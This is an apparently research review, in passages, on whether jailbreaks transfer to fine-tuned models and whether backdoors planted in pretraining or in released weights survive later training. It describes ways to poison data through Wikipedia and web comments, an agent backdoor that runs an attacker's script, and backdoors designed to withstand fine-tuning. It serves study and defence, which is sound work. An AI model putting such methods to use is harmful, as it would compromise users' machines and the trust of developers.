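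For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers that an attacker feeds to the model in place of token embeddings. The team tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and soft prompts made on one almost never worked on the others. The team then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, saving copies during training to get 13 closely related models. Soft prompts made on one of these consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the original target. Success varied a lot between runs but was clearly higher than among the unrelated models.

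The representations differed just as sharply. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. A second measure, which ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs.

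Angell and colleagues' neighbor measure also ignores rotations, so the two studies are consistent. Unrelated models can group prompts similarly but use different coordinates, in which case they may share text jailbreaks but not soft prompts. A lightly trained fine-tune has nearly the same coordinates as its base, so both kinds of attack should transfer to it from the base. Ancestry should therefore matter most for attacks that depend on exact internal coordinates. The fine-tuning here lasted at most 800 steps, though, and much longer training could move the coordinates further.

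Chat users can't give a model soft prompts, but they can often upload images. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue in the 2026 version of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* that image attacks behave like attacks on internal states because each model has its own projector. This would explain why two earlier teams couldn't make jailbreak images that transferred between vision-language models. When Gupta and colleagues optimized the attack on the projector's output instead of on the image, it did transfer.

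### Moving a prompt away from refusal

GCG, the automated attack used in much of the previous section, adds a suffix of odd-looking text to a harmful request. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied which suffixes transfer. On each of four chat models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests.

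The best overall predictor was how far a suffix moves a prompt's representation away from the model's refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers subtract the average representation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. Adding the result to a harmless prompt's representation makes the model refuse, and subtracting it from a harmful prompt's makes refusal less likely. When Ball and colleagues considered this shift alone, a one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5 percent of the variation.

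Those figures are for transfer between requests on one model. The team also tested transfer between two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama, while those made on Llama worked on Qwen more often. Similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. But Llama was harder to break, so a suffix strong enough to break it was probably more than strong enough to break Qwen.

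Other jailbreaks may work in a related way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a direction in the model's representations from one class of jailbreak and used it to make quite different classes less effective. They also found that successful jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful. A fine-tuned model that keeps this signal in the same place as its base model would be vulnerable to the same kinds of interference.

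### Images that fail after fine-tuning

Images that jailbreak a base model can fail on its fine-tunes, although they should carry over if the fine-tunes have nearly the same coordinates as the base. The strongest counterexample is in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), where Wang, Wang and colleagues made jailbreak images on two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, and tried them on versions that they had fine-tuned on 3,927 safety examples. Jailbreak images made with ordinary methods failed completely whenever the fine-tuning had changed the vision encoder.

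The team then made images that kept working when the vision encoder's weights varied slightly at random. These tolerant images, used with a text instruction about how to begin the answer, succeeded at least 86.5 percent of the time on every fine-tune. The table gives success rates in percent. The ranges for ordinary images cover three limits on how much the attacker could alter the image, plus a version with no limit.

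| Parts changed by fine-tuning | Ordinary images, 2B | Ordinary images, 7B | Tolerant images, 2B | Tolerant images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 80–95 | 85–99 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 27–52 | 41–71 | 99 | 93 |
| Language model and projector | 24–47 | 43–65 | 99 | 93 |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0 | 0 | 97 | 89 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 96 | 87 |

The high success rate depended on both the text instruction and the weight variation. The instruction by itself succeeded 2 percent of the time on the fully fine-tuned 7B model. Images made with the instruction but without the variation also succeeded 2 percent of the time, while those made with the variation but without the instruction succeeded 18 percent of the time.

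Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's response began with the intended words of agreement and contained no standard refusal phrase. Such a response doesn't necessarily give a useful harmful answer. But in a separate test without the text instruction, tolerant images raised the share of toxic continuations from 5 to 49 percent on the fully fine-tuned 7B model, so their effect wasn't limited to the opening words.

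The safety training makes this a demanding test. It also avoids a problem that arose when the team fine-tuned the 7B model's language component on general data. That derivative failed to refuse 45 percent of harmful requests without any attack, up from 0.4 percent for the base model. With ordinary images, it failed to refuse 76 to 91 percent of the time but began with the intended words only 4 to 35 percent of the time. Counting every failure to refuse as a transferred attack would have greatly exaggerated how much vulnerability the derivative inherited.

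### The margin of an attack

The ordinary images could fail even if the weakness was still there. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request when some internal score is above zero. An attack's margin, m, is its score on the base model. If fine-tuning changes the score by Δ, the score on the derivative is m + Δ. When fine-tuning lowers the score, the attack still works only if its margin is larger than the drop.

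An ordinary image might have a margin of 0.4 and a tolerant one a margin of 2. If a fine-tune lowers both margins by 0.3, they fall to 0.1 and 1.7, and both images still work. A drop of 1 leaves them at −0.6 and 1, so only the tolerant image works. After a drop of 2.5, both fail. The odd string in the two-weight model had a margin of 0.5, so it still worked after a drop of 0.2 but not after a drop of 1.

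On the base model, both images simply count as successes. A high success rate on the base therefore doesn't show that an attack will last. When Wang and colleagues put no limit on changes to the image, their ordinary images succeeded 99 percent of the time on the 7B base and 14 percent on its general-data fine-tune. With a limit, the best images succeeded slightly less often on the base, 97 percent of the time, but 35 percent of the time on the fine-tune. (On the smaller model's safety fine-tunes with an unchanged vision encoder, the unlimited images transferred best, so limits don't always help.)

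The size of the drop also depends on the attack. Suppose a harmful request scores −4 and an attack has to raise the score above zero. Attack A relies on one feature of size 5, and attack B on five features of size 1. Every feature has a weight of 1, so both attacks score −4 + 5 = 1. Now fine-tuning changes the five weights to 0.7, 1.3, 0.7, 1.3 and 0.7, and A relies on the first:

A: −4 + 5 × 0.7 = −0.5

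B: −4 + 0.7 + 1.3 + 0.7 + 1.3 + 0.7 = 0.7

Input A fails after fine-tuning and input B still works, although both had the same margin on the base model. A could also have worked if the first weight had changed differently. If fine-tuning changes each weight independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, A works about 75 percent of the time and B about 93 percent. An image that has to work on many slightly different copies of a model can't depend too heavily on any one weight, and its margin has to be large enough to cover the differences between the copies.

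This account fits the other findings. Similar representations keep Δ small, and a jailbreak's strength and its push away from refusal are rough indicators of the margin m. It also fits Tan and colleagues' result that probes could partly predict transfer from the base alone, since the margin depends on the attack and the base. The account is still an interpretation, because Wang and colleagues reported success rates rather than margins. A direct test would be to record each attack's score on the base and on the fine-tune, then check whether the attacks with small margins are the ones that fail to transfer.

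### What favors and what hinders inheritance

A derivative is most likely to inherit a vulnerability when it keeps the components that the attack acts on. Gupta and colleagues developed text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and tended to be higher on models built around the same language model. Sharing a vision component made little difference. Some of a language model's text jailbreaks will therefore probably still work after someone adds image input to it.

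Adversarial inputs carry over less well after refusal training than after training on unrelated tasks, because refusal training directly lowers the scores of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' text instruction worked 90 percent of the time on the 2B base, which was easy to break, but only 5 to 9 percent of the time after safety fine-tuning. The tolerant images still worked on the same fine-tunes at least 96 percent of the time, so a developer can't assume the weakness is gone because one old jailbreak fails.

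Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character transfer far more often than those that hide a request in a cipher. They suggest that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models, though some models may also be worse at decoding them. If quirks are the reason, a cipher that works on a base model should have a fair chance of working on its fine-tunes, which start with the same quirks, but a poor chance of working on unrelated models.

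Attacks transfer much less well to a model retrained from a new starting point than to one that has had ordinary fine-tuning. Even the tolerant images transferred poorly from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Heavily trained derivatives such as Composer 2 fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 205,000 examples, and they note that real projects often use millions. More training usually changes the scores more, so attacks with small margins should fail first, but these experiments don't show how much training it takes to stop those with large margins.

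## Can a backdoor planted during pretraining last until the model is released?

In small models, some backdoors planted during pretraining last until release. The most worrying example comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They mixed poisoned documents into the pretraining data of small language models, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands into a computer. When requests contained one trigger, the largest finished model responded 51 percent of the time with a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine. With another trigger, it did so 2 percent of the time.

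Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into a chat model or an agent, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training and reinforcement learning. Developers tend to curate their post-training data closely, so outsiders have little chance to tamper with it. Outsiders can tamper with pretraining data more easily, because anyone can publish on the web and nobody can read all the text used for pretraining.

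Every version of a model that its developer releases, and every derivative that other people build, starts from the same pretrained weights. They therefore all start with any backdoor planted during pretraining, although later fine-tuning might remove it from some of them.

### How an outsider could get text into the training data

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Training datasets use copies of Wikipedia that are released on a regular schedule, so an attacker can time edits to appear in the next copy. Carlini and colleagues had earlier estimated that at least 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia is vulnerable to this. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could have controlled up to about 0.27 percent of that data. The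 share may be smaller now, since only 0.067 percent of documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, come from Wikipedia.

Comments under web pages offer a wider route, which Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters for spam, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

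0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 750. To get 250 poisoned comments into the dataset, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages, but only about 6,300 of them would have comments. That is well within reach of automated posting. Graf and colleagues worked with archived pages, though, and spam protection on live sites could lower the rate.

Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open datasets. One poisoning campaign could therefore affect models of every size in a family, and even models that share no weights and come from several developers.

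Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

### From *Sleeper Agents* to 250 documents

In the earlier paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data and found that later safety training on clean data could fail to remove them, especially in larger models. But they poisoned the models after pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have access at that point.

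Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished chat models. One trigger made the models produce gibberish in up to 100 percent of responses. Another made them repeat their prompt, which could leak private text. The third attack had no trigger and biased the models' answers to certain comparisons, such as between two brands of printer.

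The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. It failed. With the trigger present, the finished models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones, but they often produced incoherent text, so some effect of the poisoning remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behavior.

The gibberish backdoor persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of simple backdoors depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. If it depended on the percentage, attackers would have to plant more text as models and datasets grew. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained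 on about 20 tokens per parameter, and among these the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger produce gibberish, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also didn't put these models through post-training, so although 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, we don't know from this study whether it would last until release.

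### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behavior and followed it through every stage of training an agent. They trained models from scratch with the Qwen3 architecture at three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), using 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They assumed an attacker who can publish documents that make up at most 0.1 percent of this text, and who knows nothing about the model's architecture, tokenizer, chat template or post-training.

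The backdoored behavior is a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can replace the script at any time, the same backdoor could steal files one day and delete them the next.

The team tried two triggers. The ordinary-text trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name. Such paths would come up naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything after the model's release. The other is a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page.

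Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 500,000 poisoned documents for each trigger, covering 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages. Each document presented the link between trigger and command as an ordinary technical fact. The team also tried poisoned chat transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. The transcripts worked far worse than the documents, even though they look more like the situation the attacker is aiming for. Their final success rates on the largest model were 3.2 percent with the ordinary-text trigger and zero with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a belief about the world.

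Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 clean examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks. The second stage was DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe responses, and the last was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose answers a program could check.

The team tested the backdoor by writing about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and sampling 32 responses to each. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 32 responses contained the attacker's command. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The last column instead gives the share of all responses that contained the command.

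| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning (final) | Final range over three runs | Final rate per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |
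| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.0–3.6 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.3–9.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.8–20.0 | 1.8 |

The backdoor seems to get stronger during clean supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test's chat format, which the model learns only during fine-tuning. Once it knows the format, its responses show what it learned from the poisoned data. A low attack success rate just after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the released model will be safe.

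The team never ran the commands. According to a judge model that rated a sample of them, 98.5 percent of those produced by the ordinary-text trigger would work, compared with 93.7 percent of those produced by the rare string.

### One success in 32 attempts

The 32-attempt rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who expects many agents to encounter the trigger many times and needs only one of them to run the command. The last column shows the risk to a user from a single request, which for the rare string is under 2 percent even in the largest model.

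Repeated attempts also help the attacker less than one might expect. If every request had the same 1.8 percent chance per attempt, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44 percent

The measured rate was only 10.5 percent, so the successes were concentrated in a small set of requests. The command appeared in about one of every six attempts at those requests and never in response to the others. An attacker would gain more by reaching many different tasks than by having agents retry the same one.

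### Behavior without the trigger

Users and testers who don't know the trigger would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. On 300 ordinary terminal requests, none of the poisoned models produced the command after any stage of post-training. When the team removed the rare string from its test requests, at most 0.06 percent of responses contained the command. Unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without a trigger.

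The poison didn't affect benchmark scores either. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard tests if poisoned and 58.3 percent if not. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right program to run in 67.2 percent of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6 percent for the unpoisoned model. They got the whole command exactly right in 11.5 percent of tasks, compared with 11.9 percent for the unpoisoned model.

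The test requests for the ordinary-text trigger ask the agent to set something up, but the study reports no control that uses the same requests with another company's name in the path. The poisoned models might respond to some of those with the attacker's command too, which would make the backdoor less precise than it appears but no less dangerous.

The kind of request may also explain part of the difference between the two triggers. Downloading and running a script is a natural way to set up software, but a strange response to the rare-string requests, which ask for things like a list of recently changed files. The team had removed any rare-string requests that involved downloading or installing. The ordinary-text trigger might do much worse on requests like these.

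### Why clean post-training left it in place

Clean training data almost never contains the trigger, so training on that data is unlikely to change the model's response to the trigger, as with the odd string in the two-weight model.

But clean training does remove some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during supervised fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. With 2 percent of the refusal examples poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time, but clean DPO then disabled it. Hu and colleagues ran DPO on data from the same public collection of human preferences, and the training barely affected their backdoor.

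The most likely reason for the difference is what the backdoors do. The preference data teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them, even though the trigger isn't in the data. The data has nothing to do with terminal commands. Zhang and colleagues' failed attack fits this explanation, since it also had to overcome safety training. Hu and colleagues' results fit less well, because their supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did include terminal tasks. The backdoor may have survived those stages because nothing in the tasks resembled the trigger.

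### How many documents it takes

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but they also tried smaller numbers. The table shows the final 32-attempt success rates, in percent, for the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | Not tested | 1.4 |
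| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| About 500,000 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The bottom row gives averages of three runs on 100 billion tokens. The other figures come from single runs, in which the two smaller models were pretrained on less data (15 and 40 billion tokens). With the ordinary-text trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any size, and 2,500 had no effect on the two smaller models after the full post-training.

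Hu and colleagues emphasize that the backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter model with only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data. But it worked on only 14 of 1,000 requests (1.4 percent) when each was tried 32 times, and on 0.07 percent of individual attempts.

These results are consistent with the finding that 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish output right after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested for a specific command after three further stages of training. Souly and colleagues' documents were also longer, averaging 1,680 tokens compared with about 200, so 250 of Hu and colleagues' documents contain only about an eighth as much text. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

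According to the earlier finding, the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow together. Hu and colleagues' main experiment can't test this, because all three model sizes had the same amount of clean data. The closest test is the row for 50,000 documents, where the larger models also had more data. As model size increased, success went from 0.6 to 20.8 to 0.8 percent, which fits no simple pattern. Results vary so much between runs that a single run at each size can't show whether the earlier finding holds.

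Clean data dilutes the poison, but it may also help the model learn the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples meant to make it respond to a trigger in German. Training on 5,000 of these examples alone didn't work, but adding clean examples to the same 5,000 made German responses more common. Using 20 times as many poisoned examples without any clean ones produced German responses at most 4 percent of the time. This was fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but it is a reason to doubt that either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data predicts success by itself.

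### Would the backdoor be stronger in a frontier model?

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest and most capable models to be at least as vulnerable. This is a long extrapolation from three sizes, since the larger of the two Qwen3.8 models has 600 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Results also overlapped between sizes. With the ordinary-text trigger, the best run at 0.6 billion parameters beat the worst run at 1.7 billion.

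Studies disagree about whether backdoors persist more in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* found that they do. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts. Graf and colleagues found less persistence in larger models, testing sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens with text favoring one company over a rival. This raised how often the models preferred that company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

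This bias had no trigger, so it affected the models' ordinary answers, and clean training had more opportunity to correct it. Larger models might be better both at correcting errors that show up in training and at keeping behavior that doesn't. This difference would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it directly.

The best evidence at a realistic scale comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of open-weight models. Its developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data, which ran to trillions of tokens. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 samples and was meant to switch the model's output from English to French or German. The triggers worked about 90 percent of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98 to 99 percent of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. So training on large amounts of clean data doesn't necessarily remove a simple backdoor. But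 the test had the models continue web documents, which is very different from making an agent issue a harmful command.

An attacker might also need far more poison for a frontier model. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent would be about 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. At Graf and colleagues' survival rates, that would take more than a billion web comments. If 500,000 documents were enough for a dataset of any size, the attacker would need about 13 million comments, assuming a comment could hold a whole document. We don't know which estimate is closer for this kind of backdoor.

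Frontier models also go through much more clean training after pretraining than the models Hu and colleagues tested. Their preference training took less than half an hour on eight GPUs, and their reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. The study also left out midtraining, a phase with a larger share of high-quality data that many developers now add. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. Even if larger models retain backdoors better, they may still lose them during this longer training.

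## Does a backdoor in a released model survive fine-tuning by others?

In published experiments, some backdoors kept their full success rate after fine-tuning on clean data, while others lost some or all of it. Attackers can make a backdoor considerably more likely to survive by designing it to withstand later training.

An attacker can take an open-weight model, plant a backdoor in its weights and upload the result, without having to get documents into someone else's pretraining data. Other developers, unaware of the backdoor, download the model, fine-tune it on clean data and deploy their own versions. The attacker controls every weight until release and can check that the backdoor works, but has no influence over the training that follows.

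Because many fine-tunes build on other fine-tunes, a backdoor can enter a lineage through a fine-tune instead of the original base model. It then reaches that fine-tune's descendants but not the base or its other derivatives, so someone who checked only the base would miss it.

### The first weight-poisoning attacks

Earlier researchers had mostly put backdoors into the finished model that a victim would use. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether a backdoor could survive the victim's fine-tuning. They poisoned BERT, a small language model that developers commonly fine-tuned into text classifiers. They used rare letter pairs as triggers, meant to make the finished classifier label a negative review as positive, a toxic post as harmless or a spam email as genuine.

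After fine-tuning with standard settings, the trigger changed the classification of nearly every negative review in most tests, even when the attacker had only reviews from a different website. The attacks were less effective on spam. The best one that left the spam filter accurate got 58 percent of spam emails through, perhaps because the emails contained so many other signs of spam.

Kurita and colleagues chose rare triggers because a victim's data would seldom contain them, so fine-tuning would hardly change their embeddings. But when the team raised the victim's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the attack's success rate on reviews fell from 100 to 65 percent. The classifier's accuracy on clean reviews also fell, by about two percentage points.

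### How much of an ordinary backdoor remains

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small backdoored Qwen and Llama models on clean data in two rounds. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer when a trigger followed a request to classify a film review. The first round used clean examples of the same review task. The second combined mathematics and programming with some clean reviews.

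The table gives the success rate in percent at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Kind of backdoor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Trigger optimized to work at release | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
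| Trigger optimized to last | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Cui and colleagues summarize the losses of existing methods after fine-tuning as 50 to 70 percent, but few of the individual results are close to that range. The two ordinary kinds of trigger lost most or all of their effect. Backdoors made by editing weights directly were weaker before fine-tuning but lost little of their effect, and in one model they lost none. A high success rate at release therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

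*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reaches a certain length. The trigger contains no special text. After the team fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time, down from nearly 100. The model sorted articles as accurately as one without a backdoor, so its users would have had no warning.

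This is a single experiment, and the backdoor may have been less likely to survive because its trigger was input length. Ordinary data includes long inputs but never a secret string. If some of the news articles were long enough to trigger the backdoor, the fine-tuning directly taught the model to respond to them normally.

Two studies of agents reached nearly opposite results. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fix software bugs. When a certain comment appears in the code, the backdoored agent sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time at release, but after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, it worked 8 percent of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent in a 7-billion one and 7 percent in a 30-billion one.

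By contrast, the backdoors that Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested in *Malice in Agentland* barely weakened, although nobody had designed them to survive fine-tuning. They made customer-service and web-browsing agents leak users' private information. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoors still worked more than 90 percent of the time in the customer-service agents and every time in the web agents.

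The customer-service experiment was a fairly weak test of whether the backdoor would survive, because only 70 of the clean examples in each training set came from the kind of task used in the test. The web experiment was a stronger test because its clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed, and the backdoor survived anyway. The two teams used different tasks, triggers and training settings, and neither study shows which of these differences matters.

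They do agree that reinforcement learning does little to remove the backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, this final stage of training changed the backdoor's success rate by at most two percentage points. In a separate experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, it raised the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 35 to 45 percent and left the backdoor working 99.6 percent of the time. The reward depended only on completing tasks, and the trigger never appeared during training, so nothing penalized the backdoor.

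More supervised training can weaken a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues roughly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning on the same examples, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20 to 17 percent. When they then switched to examples the model hadn't seen, it fell to 2 percent. Unlike the old examples, the new ones were failed attempts at fixing bugs, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop.

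### Backdoors designed to last

Cui and colleagues' lasting backdoor, P-Trojan, kept at least 99 percent of its effect in the main tests. Those tests favored it in one respect, because the second round of training included clean examples of film-review classification, the task the backdoor depended on. Without those reviews, the backdoor's success rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67 percent, and the model's accuracy at classifying reviews fell to 81 percent.

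Developers often mix in old data to stop a model from forgetting, and here this restored the backdoor to 100 percent. A developer who tries to preserve a model's old skills may therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to one of them.

P-Trojan did less well in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, keeping 52 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary backdoor and 80 percent for the team's own design, PersistBD. These figures come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's training data partly overlapped with the developer's. With separate data, a more realistic test, PersistBD kept 21 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 74 percent in the 7-billion one and 37 percent in the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning again made little difference.

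An attacker also has to release a model that people want to use. The largest model solved 101 of 300 test problems before the team planted the backdoor, 20 afterward, and 16 with PersistBD. Few developers would choose the backdoored model as a base. The two smaller models solved almost none of the problems to begin with, so they had little performance to lose. A backdoor that is both durable and harmless to performance may still be possible, but these coding agents don't demonstrate one in a capable model.

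### What a step of clean training does to a backdoor

Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to the trigger. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·g_c. The backdoor loss then changes by about

ΔL_b ≈ −η·(g_b·g_c) = −η·|g_b|·|g_c|·cos

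where cos is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Kurita and colleagues used this formula in 2020. If the cosine is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If it is zero, clean training has no effect, and if it is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor.

The model with two weights from the first section shows how this works. Treat the odd string as a trigger, and suppose the attacker wants a harmful request containing it to score 1. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 1.5, the request scores 0.5, so the backdoor loss is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The gradients for (w1, w2) are

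g_b = (0.5, −0.5)

g_c = (−0.2, 0)

Their dot product is −0.1, and the cosine is about −0.7. A clean training step with η = 0.1 should therefore raise the backdoor loss by 0.01, and the exact calculation gives 0.0102. The backdoor gets weaker because clean training has strengthened the refusal that the trigger has to overcome, even though w2, the weight that responds to the trigger, hasn't changed.

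To build P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues looked for a trigger whose gradient pointed in a similar direction to that of the clean task. They reported a cosine similarity of 0.60 between the two gradients, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary trigger. After clean training on film reviews, P-Trojan still worked 100 percent of the time, while the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent.

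The backdoor with the higher cosine did survive better. But the ordinary backdoor's cosine of 0.20 is also positive, so according to the formula, clean training should have helped it too. Instead, it lost almost a third of its success rate, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the problem may be how Cui and colleagues measured the cosine. The formula requires gradients with respect to the weights that training changes, but they used gradients with respect to the last layer's token representations. Two tasks can have closely aligned gradients there and still change the weights in different directions. The formula also describes only one small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and the gradients change along the way.

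There is a more basic difficulty. Once a model has learned a backdoor well, the backdoor loss is close to its minimum, where g_b is close to zero. The formula then predicts almost no change whatever the cosine is, and the next term in the expansion matters more:

½·η²·g_cᵀ·H·g_c

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. At a minimum of that loss, this term can't be negative, so moving the weights either leaves the backdoor as it was or weakens it. The term grows with the square of the learning rate. Kurita and colleagues' change of learning rate would multiply the first term by 2.5 and this one by 6.25, which roughly fits the sharp drop they saw. The fit is not exact because their optimizer adjusted the size of each weight's step instead of following the plain gradient.

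### Compatibility and strength

Zhan and colleagues provide a better test because they measured gradients with respect to the weights. Their compatibility measure is |g_c|·cos, so it has the same sign as the cosine.

| Model | Backdoor | Compatibility | Success after clean fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | −0.121 | 8 |
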